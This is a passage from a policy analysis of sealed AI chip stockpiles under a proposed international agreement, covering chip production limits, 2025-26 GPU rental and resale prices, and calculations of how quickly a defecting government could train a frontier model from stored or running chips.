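After five years of doubling, the active fleet is 32 times its original size and the stockpile's share of the world's computing is 1/33. Recent growth was faster, and at 2.5 times a year the share would fall to 1%. In the third case, active chips wear out and the fleet shrinks to 0.91⁵, or 62%, of its original size, so the stockpile's share rises to 1/1.62 even though the sealed chips are no better than before.

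The stockpile's starting size affects these results less than the fleet's growth rate does. If the parties sealed four-fifths of all capacity instead of half, a fleet that doubles every year would need only two more years to bring the stockpile's share down to 3%. Failures in storage matter even less. The pessimistic survival fraction of 83% after ten years would cut the share in the second case from 50% to 45%. A stockpile therefore becomes insignificant over time almost entirely because of new production.

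The share also doesn't show who owns the chips. Epoch AI estimates that since 2022 about 72% of AI computing capacity has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including the chips China makes itself. Suppose every country sealed half its chips and production only replaced failures. The combined stockpile would stay at 50% of world capacity, of which 36 percentage points would be American and 5 Chinese. If China broke its seals, its running capacity would double from 5% to 10% of the world's total, still far less than the 36% the United States had running. The United States could go from 36% to 72%. Each government would compare the other's part of the stockpile with its own running chips.

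### Limits on making new chips

The parties to an agreement would put large numbers of working chips into storage only if verification were fairly poor or they were very cautious. They would also have to decide whether to let factories keep adding to the active fleet. MIRI's draft agreement would allow production to continue where inspectors can follow new chips from the factory to a monitored facility, and halt it where they cannot.

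The notes on If Anyone Builds It describe a system in which inspectors would track AI chips through the making of logic dies and high-bandwidth memory, then packaging, testing and server assembly. AI chips have large memory and specialised circuits for multiplying matrices, so inspectors could tell them from phone chips made in the same factories. The notes favour continued production because the chips would do useful work, but offer a complete ban as the alternative if monitoring and preventing smuggling proved infeasible. Even under a ban, inspectors would have to visit factories to confirm that they had closed or were making something else.

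Epoch AI estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents reached China illegally by the end of 2025, despite American export controls. Its median estimate of 660,000 is about a third of all the AI computing in China. A treaty with inspectors inside the factories should work better than export rules that depend largely on what sellers and customs officers notice. But the estimate spans a fivefold range even though the chips come mostly from one company, which suggests that a finding of "not feasible" is a real possibility. That finding would lead to the third case in the table, in which the stockpile's share rises.

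The outcome under monitored production would probably fall between the first two cases. The draft bans research into better chips, but factories could go on making existing designs, so the active fleet would still grow. Suppose the parties seal half the world's capacity and production then stays at the previous year's level. If capacity had been growing 2.5 times a year, each year's production would equal 60% of the total stock at the time of sealing. After five years, the active fleet would be seven times its original size and the stockpile's share of the total would be 13%. After ten years, the share would still be 7%, because production would add the same amount each year instead of growing.

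In this scenario, if inspectors cannot verify what today's chips are doing, new H100s pose the same problem as old ones, and the parties would be making accelerators only to seal them. Production makes more sense if the new chips have security features that the old ones lack. The parties could then store the old chips temporarily while building a verifiable fleet to replace them, and the stockpile's share would decline. Scher and colleagues allow two to five years for developing the features, and production would take several more years. The parties would also have to exempt these chips from the ban on new designs, or at least allow changes that improve security without adding speed.

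The second premise therefore depends on chip production. It holds if production grows as it did before the agreement, holds weakly if production continues at a constant rate, and fails under a cap or a ban. Even where it holds, the stored chips' share falls because the active fleet grows, and a government that breaks out of the agreement can also seize the permitted-use chips on its own territory.

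Stored chips would start becoming obsolete again if one party cheated by secretly continuing chip research. That party could field faster accelerators while its rival's stockpile stayed at the level of the year it was sealed. The rival's chips would then lose value as a hedge against the party they were meant to guard against, and the rival might not know it.

Under a production ban, the stored chips might be more useful as spare parts, because permitted-use chips would keep failing and no factory could supply replacements. If the parties amended the rules to let inspectors release one sealed chip for each failed chip destroyed, a stockpile the same size as the active fleet could replace losses of 9% a year for about eleven years. After five years, the stockpile would make up 35% of all remaining chips, compared with 62% if it stayed sealed.

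## What prices of older accelerators show about their usefulness

In 2026 a customer agreed to rent A100s until 2029, even though the chip dates from 2020 and its specifications make it look nearly worthless beside a Rubin. Prices can show usefulness that isn't clear from specifications, because a paying customer has compared the old chip with everything else on offer. Prices can also mislead, because a chip has several kinds of value that may not rise and fall together.

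A company that buys accelerators spreads their cost over an assumed number of years, called the accounting life. If it spends $60 billion and assumes six years, it records $10 billion of depreciation a year. If it assumes three years, it records $20 billion a year, which lowers its reported profit by $10 billion a year for the first three years, although the chips and the cash paid for them are the same. Resale value is what a buyer would pay for a chip outright, and rental value is what a customer pays for an hour of its use. Strategic value, which has no market price, is what the chip contributes to a government's aims, such as finishing a forbidden training run quickly, and it includes hedge value.

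### The depreciation dispute of late 2025

In November 2025 Michael Burry, an investor famous for predicting the American housing collapse of 2008, accused large technology companies of inflating their profits by assuming that chips last too long. According to Ma, he estimated that they would understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. AFP's *AI's $400 bn problem* (2025) reports that Burry considers a lifespan of two or three years realistic, compared with the usual assumption of about six. Burry could profit from a fall in technology shares. AFP also quotes Gil Luria of the financial firm D.A. Davidson, who warned that chips lose 85 to 90% of their market value within three to four years.

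Nvidia defended useful lives of four to six years for its chips. It benefits when chips hold their value, because customers can then borrow more easily, but it also benefits when old chips seem useless, because customers then buy new ones sooner. Eight months earlier, its chief executive, Jensen Huang, had told an audience that there were few circumstances in which Hopper, the generation that includes the H100, was still fine once Blackwell was available.

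Nvidia also pointed to the second-hand market, where chips that no longer suit frontier training can be sold to buyers who want to run finished models. Mihir Kshirsagar, who directs a technology policy clinic at Princeton University, examined this defence in Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans*. He has no evident commercial stake, though he was defending a claim he had made earlier about competition in the industry. He argues that resale justifies lives of five or six years only if there are enough buyers for the old chips, new chips arrive no faster than those buyers can absorb the old ones, and rents show that demand is strong.

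Kshirsagar doubted all three. Nvidia's data-centre sales exceeded $115 billion a year, far more than the likely buyers of used chips could spend. Each new generation did more work per watt, so the owner of a data centre with limited power would earn more by replacing its chips. H100 rents had fallen by 70%, from over $8 an hour to about $2.50. On 17 December 2025, the price-data firm Silicon Data put H100 rents at $2.10 an hour and A100 rents at $1.35. Kshirsagar concluded that rents had fallen to operating costs plus a small margin.

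That conclusion seems too strong. At 1.4 kilowatts per H100, including cooling, and 8 cents a kilowatt-hour, electricity costs 11 cents an hour. Even if the building, staff and networking cost five times as much as the electricity, the total is only 67 cents an hour, less than a third of the rent. The A100's price is also hard to reconcile with a collapse to running costs. It rented for 64% of the H100's price, though it has only 32% of the H100's 16-bit speed. But it has the same amount of memory and 60% of the memory bandwidth, which matters more for running finished models. One day's prices can't establish that customers were paying for bandwidth, but they are consistent with Nvidia's account of old chips moving to running finished models.

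Alpine Macro replied to the pessimists in December. Besides the software gains on the A100, it cited growing demand for running models, where a larger number of old chips can often replace the newest ones. It wrote that Google was still running seven- and eight-year-old chips of its own design at full capacity. It also expected China to keep buying, through the black market if necessary. Alpine Macro sells advice to investors, and its note didn't establish what would happen to rents once Blackwell chips became plentiful.

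### H100 rents in 2026

*The Great GPU Shortage* (SemiAnalysis, 2026) reports that the price of one-year H100 rental contracts rose almost 40%, from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. The figures come from an index published by the research firm SemiAnalysis, which surveys more than 100 cloud companies, buyers and sellers each month. Each price is the midpoint between the 25th and 75th percentiles of that month's survey. SemiAnalysis checks the survey against actual transactions, including some that it arranges. It also sells the full data to institutions, so it gains from interest in the market.

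SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* gives a longer history and a second index that combines contract prices with hourly prices from cloud companies and marketplaces.

| Period | One-year H100 contract, per hour | Midpoint | Composite index |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2023 | $2.70–3.40 | $3.05 | |
| First quarter of 2024 | $2.50–3.10 | $2.80 | $5.78 |
| First quarter of 2025 | $1.80–2.10 | $1.95 | $3.60 |
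| October 2025 | $1.45–1.95 | $1.70 | $2.84 |
| March 2026 | $2.00–2.70 | $2.35 | $2.80 |
| April 2026 | $2.10–2.70 | $2.40 | |

In April 2026, a one-year contract cost 21% less than in early 2023, although Nvidia had since launched a chip more than twice as fast. The composite index hardly moved between October and March. SemiAnalysis explains that cloud companies rarely change their hourly prices, so a shortage first appears as a lack of available chips. By February, H100s rented by the hour were sold out.

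Later figures from different sources don't agree well. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) gives a transaction price of $2.74 an hour for mid-October and a median of $3.53 across 36 advertised listings. Advertised prices therefore overstated what customers paid by more than a quarter. Nebius, a cloud company, raised its H100 list price from $3.85 to $4.50 on 1 October, according to Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices*.

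The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which has large investments in AI, published rents collected by the data startup Ornn. According to Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*, H100 rents had risen 35% since January, and A100 rents had also risen. A Russian report on the same data, *ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia* (2026), gives rises of 54% for the H100 and 9% for the A100. Its figures for all the chips range from 9% to 143%. Asianet Newsable gives the same range for the gap between actual rents and a six-year depreciation schedule, so the Russian report may have mistaken that gap for the rise in rents.

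It also describes H100 rents falling about 23% below their January level during the first quarter, when SemiAnalysis's contract prices were rising steeply. Prices for short rentals and yearly contracts can diverge for a while, but a gap that wide is a reason not to treat any single index as the market price. Ornn's data are also volatile. Semafor's *The future of AI is an AI futures market* reports a 63% rise in H100 rents in one month, though the chips were no more capable at the end of it. Ornn has a deal with the owner of the New York Stock Exchange, which plans to sell futures on computing prices, and price swings attract customers to futures.

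### Renewed contracts and second-hand sales

The A100 contract that runs into 2029 is with CoreWeave, which rents out accelerators. Its chief executive, Mike Intrator, disclosed the contract on an earnings call in August 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *CoreWeave proves Nvidia's aging AI GPUs from 2020 can generate profit*. He had earlier said that CoreWeave rented a batch of H100s to a new customer at 95% of the original price as soon as their first contract expired. The A100 contract will end nine years after the chip's launch, but the chips it covers may be several years younger. The company's finance chief added that capacity due for renewal was a very small share of the fleet, so these contracts may not be typical.

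By November, CoreWeave was reporting that rents for the A100 and H100 generations had risen 30 to 50% in a single quarter, according to Gulf News' *CoreWeave Q3 revenue surges 168%, raises 2026 forecast* (2026). IBTimes Australia's *CoreWeave Stock Soars Nearly 20% After Blowout Third Quarter* (2026) describes consistent increases of 25% in July and another 10% later in the quarter, which compound to 37.5%. But CoreWeave badly needs lenders to believe that its chips keep their value. It has about $47 billion of debt, and CoreWeave (2026) reported third-quarter interest costs of $846 million, four times its operating income. Jim Chanos, a short seller who profits when share prices fall, puts CoreWeave's pre-tax return on invested capital at only 2 to 3%.

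Renewals at good prices show that old chips still had buyers in 2026, which Kshirsagar had doubted. They don't settle the accounting dispute, because Burry's estimate covers the years to 2028 and, unlike hourly rent, resale value depends on how many more years the chip will last. Suppose an installed H100 earns $2.74 an hour, costs 67 cents an hour to run and is rented out 80% of the time. It makes about $14,500 a year. If that continues for four years, the owner collects $58,000 before interest, but only $29,000 if rents drop to running costs after two. H100s cost about $31,000 each in 2025, by MIRI's figures, so an installed one could be worth more than it cost or somewhat less, depending on how long the shortage lasts. If it lost 85 to 90% of its value, as Luria predicted, it would sell for three or four months' earnings, which would make sense only if rents were about to collapse.

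Sale prices are rarer than rents. One comes from Shanghai Metals Market (SMM), a price-reporting company that also covers computing. SMM's *Index consolidates, H200 rental spot budget anchored at 134,000* reports an offer of a complete H100 server for 3.4 million yuan, equal to 40 months' rent at the highest rate then charged in the Shanghai region. At eight chips per server and seven yuan to the dollar, that is about $61,000 per chip, roughly double MIRI's figure. American export controls probably account for some of the difference. SMM cautions that a single quote can't represent the market.

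SMM's *H100 five-year closed-end price rises to 84,000, index still consolidates* describes a Chinese provider asking 84,000 yuan a month per server for a five-year lease, only 3.4% less than another provider's monthly price for a one-year lease. The provider and a potential customer were still negotiating in October. If the customer signs, it will still be paying for H100s in 2031.

The closest commercial parallel to a sealed stockpile is a consignment in a bonded warehouse in Hong Kong. SMM's *H100 long-term contract at 87,000, 910C first quoted at 66,000* reports that about 100 H100 servers from the consignment sold in one week of September 2026. Buyers had to inspect the servers, confirm who owned them and pay in full before moving them. Boxed accelerators can evidently find buyers, but SMM doesn't report how long the servers had been in the warehouse, whether anyone had used them or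 how many worked.

### Why a shortage raises the price of old chips

A customer who can choose between an old chip and a new one will pay for the old one only in proportion to the work it does:

p_old ≤ p_new × s

A customer who can rent either chip should pay no more for the old one than the new chip's hourly rent multiplied by the old chip's relative speed on the customer's job. An H100 has 44% of a B200's speed, so if a B200 costs $5 an hour, the customer should pay at most $2.20 for an H100. At Nebius's October list price of $8.50 for a B200, the limit rises to $3.74. If every B200 is taken, this limit doesn't apply, and the customer will pay up to what the work is worth. Nebius asks $4.50 for an H100, which is above the limit, so customers who pay it either can't get a B200 or have work that gains less from a B200 than the 44% figure suggests.

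H100 rents rose because demand from AI agents and image and video generators grew faster than supply. Before late 2025, most people in the industry had expected rents to fall as Blackwell chips arrived, because those chips do the same work much more cheaply. According to SemiAnalysis, new chips such as Blackwell can produce 30 times as many tokens a second as Hopper chips did a year earlier. By March 2026, customers had booked all the capacity due to open before August or September. Some laboratories renewed their H100 contracts as well as taking new chips, so those H100s didn't return to the market.

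Rising memory prices made the shortage worse. SemiAnalysis estimated in the first quarter of 2026 that contract prices for conventional server memory were heading for about five times their level a year earlier. Server makers then raised the price of AI servers by more than the extra cost of the memory. Some cloud companies delayed or abandoned new data centres because the expected rents no longer justified the expense, and their would-be customers competed for H100s instead. An H100 already has its memory, so its owner avoided the increase. A sealed stockpile would have the same advantage if a government opened it during a memory shortage.

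Electricity and chip factories also limit supply, as Vlad Galabov of the research firm Omdia told a conference covered in Broadband Breakfast's *AI Compute Shortage Challenges ‘Bubble’ Narrative* (2026). But a power shortage doesn't always favour the newest chips, although Kshirsagar assumed it would. Tom's Hardware reports that a server with eight A100s draws 6.5 kilowatts and suits older air-cooled halls, which typically supply about 20 kilowatts per rack. A rack of 72 Blackwell chips needs 120 to 140 kilowatts and liquid cooling. The owner of an old hall can't swap one for the other without rebuilding the hall, so the practical choice may be between running A100s and leaving it empty. Even where the swap is possible, it brings in less than Kshirsagar expected. At Nebius's prices, and assuming each chip uses twice its rated power, a B200 earns about a third more per kilowatt than an H100,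 before subtracting the cost of buying the B200.

Scarcity doesn't raise the price of every old chip. *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* (Sarı, 2026) tracks advertised prices for 17 models at 75 providers. Between October 2024 and November 2026, the median hourly price rose from $1.35 to $1.60 for chips launched from 2020 to 2023, but fell by 40%, from $1.77 to $1.06, for the "Legacy" group. The legacy group was more expensive in 2024, which suggests that changes in the listings distort the comparison. Even so, the result fits a market in which the A100 and H100 are still fast enough for common models and many of their predecessors are not.

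The shortage may not last. In a July 2026 forecast, RenewEconomy's *Spitting chips* predicts that supply will catch up with demand around 2028, and that rents for older generations will then fall towards running costs. Waters (2026), in *The Pump Before the Dump*, a sceptical investment newsletter, cites a SemiAnalysis note of 25 November for the claim that SpaceX cut its Blackwell rents by up to 35%. This is a second-hand account of one company's prices, but cheaper Blackwell chips would lower H100 rents too. Kshirsagar had assumed that new chips would be plentiful, so his argument would then have been early rather than wrong.

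### Commercial prices and strategic value

Rental prices in 2026 make it hard to argue that a four-year-old accelerator is obsolete in practice. But these prices mostly reflect commercial work, and much of the demand comes from running finished models, which an agreement might permit anyway. SemiAnalysis says that H100s can also offer the best value for training, which would matter more for breakout, but it gives no figures and earns money by helping to arrange rentals.

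A breakout would cost a government little at market prices. 1,600 H100s would take 7.3 days, or about 280,000 chip-hours, to reach MIRI's prohibited level of 10^24 FLOP. Those chip-hours would cost $480,000 at the October 2025 contract price and $770,000 at the October 2026 transaction price. No government would change its plans over the difference, and the chips would do the same amount of computation at either price.

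For the same reason, a fall in rental prices would not make a stockpile safe. If a glut after 2028 made the H100 commercially worthless, a government that badly wanted a model could still run its sealed H100s at a loss, though they would make up a smaller share of all computing power. High rental prices are equally poor evidence of danger, because a memory shortage or a popular video generator can cause them.

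Rents also pay for the data hall, the network and the replacement of failed chips. A commercial buyer of a stored board would deduct the cost of testing it, finding a server and waiting for space in a data centre, and might offer very little. A government that had kept its halls and spare parts would have no reason to make these deductions.

An agreement would change these prices. A ban on large training runs would reduce demand, while limits on chip production would make existing chips scarcer, and it's hard to predict which effect would be larger. If rents stayed at $2.74 an hour, owners would lose up to $24,000 a year in rent on each sealed H100, or $2.4 billion on a hundred thousand of them. They would press for compensation or for permission to run the chips under monitoring. At $31,000 or more apiece, the chips would also be worth stealing, and thieves could sell them to buyers with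 no interest in breaking the agreement.

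## Breakout time from an ageing stockpile compared with destruction

How soon a government can train a model with the chips in a sealed stockpile depends on how many still work, how fast they are, how long they take to restart and how much computation the model needs. Their market price matters little. A rival also has to consider what the government could do without the stockpile, because destroying it would leave other chips in the country and perhaps factories making more.

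### Reaching a threshold or overtaking a rival

A party achieves absolute breakout when it completes a dangerous amount of computation, regardless of how much computing power other countries have. It achieves relative breakout when it overtakes its rivals. Technical obsolescence makes only relative breakout harder. A million stored H100s perform the same number of operations per second however fast newer chips become, but if new chips are a hundred times faster, a rival can match the stockpile with 10,000 of them.

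Whether governments should worry more about how much computation a country has or about which country is ahead depends on the danger they have in mind. Scher and colleagues think that anyone who built a superintelligence would threaten everyone, so a country in last place is as dangerous as the leader once it has enough computation. A government that mainly fears losing military or economic ground cares more about who is ahead. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) takes this second view and judges the stability of an agreement by how much the first party to defect improves its chance of winning.

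Obsolescence can indirectly affect absolute breakout time if the model a party is trying to match changes. A party that wanted to match its rivals' latest model, rather than one from the year it sealed its chips, would need more computation each time those rivals trained a bigger model. If an agreement actually stopped such training, the amount of computation needed would not grow in this way.

### The breakout formula

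For absolute breakout, the time is

T = D + C / (N × s × v × u)

D is the restart delay, C is the required FLOP, N is the number of stored chips, s is the survival fraction and v is the peak speed of one chip in FLOP per second. Utilisation, u, is the share of peak speed that the chips reach in training. It is always below 100% because chips spend time waiting for data from memory and for results from other chips.

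The restart delay covers everything a party must do before training begins, including restoring power and cooling, repairing servers and reconnecting the network. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, cites Epoch AI's construction times of about four months for the fastest frontier data centre so far and twelve months for the fastest planned gigawatt site. A million H100s would draw about 1.4 gigawatts, so a party that had to build new halls for them might need a year. One that had kept its old halls and grid connection might need only weeks. The examples below hold the delay at 120 days to show the effects of the other terms.

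Suppose a party stores one million H100s, 90% of them survive, and the surviving chips run at 40% utilisation towards a target of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Together they perform 3.56 × 10²⁰ FLOP a second (900,000 × 989 × 10¹² × 0.4) and finish in 1.4 million seconds, or about 16 days. If only half the chips survive, the run takes about 29 days.

| H100s stored | Computing time, 90% survive | Computing time, 50% survive | Total with a 120-day restart |
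|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 16 days | 29 days | 136–149 days |
| 100,000 | 163 days | 293 days | 283–413 days |
| 10,000 | 4.5 years | 8.0 years | 4.8–8.3 years |

If 50% of a million stored chips still work instead of 90%, a breakout of four and a half months takes only 13 days longer. Destroying 90% of the million chips would add nearly five months. Storage would have to be very bad for half the chips to fail, since even in the pessimistic dormancy calculation 83% still worked after ten years. Ageing matters more when the stockpile is small, because computing then takes up most of the breakout time.

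If chips that passed a short test kept failing during the run and utilisation dropped to 30%, the run would take 22 days instead of 16. The example uses 16-bit arithmetic, however. Under MIRI's assumption of 8-bit arithmetic at half the peak speed, each chip would do 2.5 times as much useful work and the run would take less than a week.

### What the target stands for

The figure of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP is Epoch AI's September 2025 estimate of the computation used to train xAI's Grok 4, a leading model that summer. It is a realistic size for a frontier training run, but not a known threshold for danger. People have used Grok 4 for more than a year without the catastrophes the agreement is meant to prevent. Nobody knows how much more computation a dangerous model would need, or whether a smaller run with better methods would be enough.

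Because of this uncertainty, Scher and colleagues set their prohibition at 10²⁴ FLOP, 500 times lower. They consider it much worse to set the limit too high than too low. By that standard, even a stockpile of 10,000 H100s is dangerous, because it would pass the limit in just over three days if 90% of the chips survived and in six days if half did.

A commenter in *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* gives a much higher figure, 4 × 10²⁸ FLOP, for Agent-5, a fictional superhuman system in the AI Futures Project's earlier scenario *AI 2027*. The figure is useful as a high case. A million stored H100s would need 3.6 years to reach it if 90% survived storage and 6.4 years if 50% did. The lower survival rate would give other governments almost three more years to notice and respond.

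The formula also assumes a single training run that starts from scratch. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists dismantling data centres, chips and chip production among possible ways to lengthen breakout time. But it warns that breakout time could be very short, even with limited hardware, if AI systems that can automate AI research already exist. Countries might then have to delete those systems as well, and it would be difficult to verify that they had.

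A party with such systems would use its stockpile to run many copies of them as researchers. Extra hardware speeds up this work less than it speeds up a training run. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* reports an estimate by the AI Futures Project that ten times as much computing makes AI-driven research about five times as fast. At that rate, a fall in chip survival from 90% to 50% would slow the research by a factor of 1.5, compared with 1.8 for a training run. Chip failures therefore offer even less protection against this route.

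### Better algorithms and old chips

As algorithms improve, developers need fewer FLOP to reach a given capability, so C falls while the chips sit in storage. Scher and colleagues assume a threefold improvement each year, based on a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues. Ho and colleagues examined language models published between 2012 and 2023 and estimated that the computation needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. That range is equivalent to a yearly improvement of 1.8 to 5.3 times. Progress can also come in jumps. They estimate that the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, reduced the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to about two years of ordinary progress.

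An agreement could slow algorithmic progress. Scher and colleagues think their proposed research restrictions are enforceable, partly because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute, but they don't estimate how much progress would continue under the restrictions. In a discussion of *AI 2040*, one participant imagines a covert project that makes one or two orders of magnitude of algorithmic progress between 2030 and 2040, equivalent to improving by a factor of 1.26 or 1.58 each year. Both rates are well below the historical range.

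The table applies these rates to 100,000 H100s that all work when inspectors seal them and then fail at 1.8% a year, the pessimistic rate from the dormancy calculation. The times are for training a model as capable as Grok 4 and leave out the restart delay.

| Algorithmic progress | At sealing | After 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 146 days | 160 days | 175 days |
| 10 times in ten years | 146 days | 51 days | 18 days |
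| 100 times in ten years | 146 days | 16 days | 2 days |
| 3 times a year | 146 days | 16 hours | 4 minutes |

Progress of just 1.8% a year would cancel the loss of chips. Under any of the positive rates in the table, the stockpile becomes more dangerous the longer it stays in storage, and after ten years nearly all of the breakout time is restart delay. Inspectors would then lengthen breakout much more by keeping boards apart from their servers, switches and power connections than by waiting for chips to fail.

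The four-minute figure is not a forecast, because it assumes that the historical trend continues for another decade under an agreement meant to stop it. If it did, the required computation would be 8.5 × 10²¹ FLOP, which sixteen H100s could complete in a week on MIRI's assumptions. MIRI would leave a cluster of that size unsupervised, so the agreement would already have failed whatever the parties had done with their stockpiles.

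Some improvements also help large training runs much more than small ones. A commenter on *AI 2040* estimates, without giving evidence, that about 90% of algorithmic progress is of this kind. If that is roughly right, a sealed stockpile of a million chips would benefit fully from new methods, while a few hundred hidden chips would gain much less. Forethought suggests steering research towards such methods to limit covert projects. This would help against small hidden clusters but not against a party that opens a large stockpile.

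Secrecy also affects how much of the progress a party could use. *AI 2040* recommends Plan A, under which companies publish their new algorithms and governments decide which are too dangerous to use. Forethought objects that a party could gain a big advantage almost at once by using all the banned algorithms. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* estimates that 38% of all progress would leak to covert projects in usable form if research were public, 24% if auditors released only filtered reports, and 7% if auditors worked in long-term isolation. These are personal estimates by one of the plan's authors, but they suggest that the rules on publishing research could change a stockpile's breakout time more than a decade of corrosion would.

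### What destruction leaves behind

After a party destroys its stockpile, its largest remaining source of computing is often the chips it was permitted to keep using. Suppose a party with two million H100s destroys one million and keeps the other million running under inspection. It can expel the inspectors and seize the running chips, which already have power, cooling and trained staff. Those chips would need 15 days to complete 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, plus any time needed to replace slow network links that the inspectors had required. If the first million had been sealed in storage instead of destroyed, with a restart delay of 120 days, they would still be switched off when that run ended.

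Some chips will also be missing from the count. The Center for a New American Security judges in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) that smuggling into China has probably been large enough to undermine American export controls significantly. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* gives a median estimate that a competent Chinese covert project could divert 0.5% of the world's computing. That percentage of the 20.2 million frontier chips that Epoch AI has counted would be about 100,000 chips.

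Counting errors matter most when the cuts are deep. In the earlier example of a 90% cut that misses 5% of the stock, a party with a million chips keeps 150,000, which is 50% more than intended. A training run the size of Grok 4's would then take 98 days of computing instead of 146. With a 50% cut, the same error would leave only 10% more chips than intended. If the chips removed by the cut were sealed in storage rather than destroyed, the party could also add them later.

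Factories may replace the chips the parties destroy. In the earlier example, factories produce 60% of the original stock each year. At that constant rate, the party with two million H100s would get 1.2 million new ones a year and could replace the destroyed million in ten months. It would first have to get the new chips out of monitored facilities or seize them there.

### Breakout when production continues, is capped or stops

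Premises 3 and 4 of the argument for storage both depend on what other computing the party can use. Premise 3 is that breakout depends on the stockpile's share of all computing, and premise 4 is that keeping the chips adds little to breakout.

The table shows the party from the earlier example, with a million sealed H100s and a million running ones, five years after sealing. We assume that 90% of the sealed chips work and join the run after 120 days, that the party can use its running chips immediately, and that algorithms have not improved. The first three rows use the same growth rates as the earlier table of stockpile shares: yearly doubling, replacement of failures only, and no production, with losses of 9% a year. In the last row, the parties have also destroyed the running chips and the factories.

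| World | Running capacity (H100-equivalents) | Time to 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, stockpile destroyed | Same, stockpile kept | Time to 4 × 10²⁸ FLOP, stockpile destroyed | Same, stockpile kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Production continues | 32 million | 11 hours | 11 hours | 37 days | 37 days |
| Production capped | 1 million | 15 days | 15 days | 3.2 years | 1.8 years |
| Production stops | 620,000 | 23 days | 23 days | 5.1 years | 2.3 years |
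| Everything else destroyed | None | A decade or more | 136 days | A decade or more | 3.9 years |

If production continues, premise 4 holds for both targets. The stockpile has shrunk to 3% of the party's computing, and the party doesn't need it. This offers little reassurance, because the party can reach the larger target in just over a month with its running chips alone. Destroying the old chips or leaving them to age would make almost no difference to the breakout time.

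If production is capped at replacement, the running chips would finish a Grok 4-sized run before the stored ones had restarted, so the stockpile would save no time. For the larger target, it would cut the time by more than a year. Premise 4 is therefore true for runs that take less time than the restart delay and false for much longer ones. If production stops and the running chips wear out, the stockpile would save nearly three years.

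Premise 4 fails completely in the last row. The figure of a decade or more there is Scher and colleagues' estimate of the rebuilding time. They worry that allowing chips to exist at all could make breakout time too short, but they accept the risk because they want to preserve safe uses of AI and are optimistic about verification and enforcement. A sealed stockpile would shorten a ten-year delay to a few months without providing any of those uses. The restart might take longer than 120 days in a world with no factories for spare parts, but it would hardly take ten years.

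Premise 3 is a weak claim about absolute breakout in all four worlds. A stockpile takes no longer to reach a threshold when it makes up 3% of a party's computing than when it is the party's only hardware. The share determines how much sooner the party gets there by using all its hardware. The share matters more directly in a race, but it can change overnight, and Plan A shows how.

Forethought calculates from the AI Futures Project's figures that, under that plan, total running computing would increase about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. American data centres would be in Mongolia, within easy reach of Chinese forces, and Chinese ones in Canada, so that each side could destroy the other's if the deal collapsed. Both would then fall back on "cold storage" at home, which *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* describes as a smaller and less frightening amount of computing.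 A stockpile the size of the original fleet would be one ten-thousandth of the total in 2040, but nearly all that remained if each side destroyed the other's data centres.

*Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* cites a plan co-author's estimate of about a 50% chance that an international slowdown would break down or deteriorate significantly within ten years. A rule that ignored stored chips because they had become a tiny share of the total would be least useful during such a breakdown, the event the chips were stored for.

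Forethought doubts that either country would destroy the data centres, since both would lose most of their AI industry. If the running fleet survived, the danger would come from its size. The AI Futures Project's estimate of how research speeds up with computing implies that an AI-driven burst of progress would be 25 times as fast in 2033 as in 2030, and about 600 times as fast in 2040. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* replies that some steps can't be hurried, such as waiting a week for the result of an experiment. This is a good reason to doubt the 600-fold figure, but even a much smaller speed-up would make an old stockpile irrelevant next to the fleet.

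### A covert project after the factories have gone

When the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040* in July 2026, readers discussed whether governments should dismantle the chip supply chain instead of building more data centres. One critic proposed destroying a large part of the existing chips, the factories and the lithography machines, then dispersing the teams that knew how to make them. The critic expected that if the agreement later collapsed, countries would need 10 to 20 years to rebuild the supply chain and train advanced AI again.

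The reply apparently came from the project's own team, since its writer mentioned a model of AI progress and covert sites that "we have". The writer thought the proposal might be as good as Plan A or better, but argued that a covert project with 100,000 chips would gain little strategic advantage in Plan A and might gain a lot once everyone else had given up their chips. By 2040 such a project could be a few years from fully automating AI research, and superintelligence might follow within a few more. The writer wasn't sure which world would be safer.

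The critic was less worried about covert projects, arguing that governments willing to destroy their own lithography machines would probably be too afraid of AI to start one. The critic put the chance that spies would discover such a project at over 70%, after which other countries would very likely bomb it. A secret AI would also find it harder to take power without large data centres and robot factories to use. Another commenter objected that fear of AI doesn't remove the temptation to cheat, because each country could gain power from a model slightly better than the treaty allowed.

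The numbers support the reply's main point. A project with a hundred thousand working H100s would take 146 days to match Grok 4's training run, whether under Plan A or after dismantling. Over ten years of continuous use, losing 9% of its chips a year, it could complete about 8 × 10²⁷ FLOP in either case, or sixteen such runs, and better algorithms would make the later runs more productive. Under Plan A, the project would have less than a millionth of the world's computing power by 2040, but after dismantling it might be the largest AI project on Earth.

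The critic also suggested that most chips break after about five years of use, which would badly hurt a project unable to buy more. This seems too strong. At Meta's fault rate, 62% of the chips would still work after five years even if every fault were permanent, and a customer has rented A100s until 2029. A covert project could also keep half its chips switched off as spares, which would age slowly.

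A sealed stockpile of a million H100s would be ten times the size of the covert project raised as a concern in the reply, though its location would be known and inspectors would notice broken seals much sooner than spies would find a hidden site. If governments dismantled the chip factories but kept their stockpiles, each holder would have a route to breakout that countries without a stockpile couldn't match for ten years or more. Dismantling the supply chain therefore strengthens the case for destroying stored chips too.

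### Racing from storage

In relative breakout, a party's head start matters more than the time it needs for one run. If two rivals store equal stockpiles and both start reopening them on the same day, ageing slows both and neither gains an advantage. A party gets ahead by starting before its rival notices or by restarting faster.

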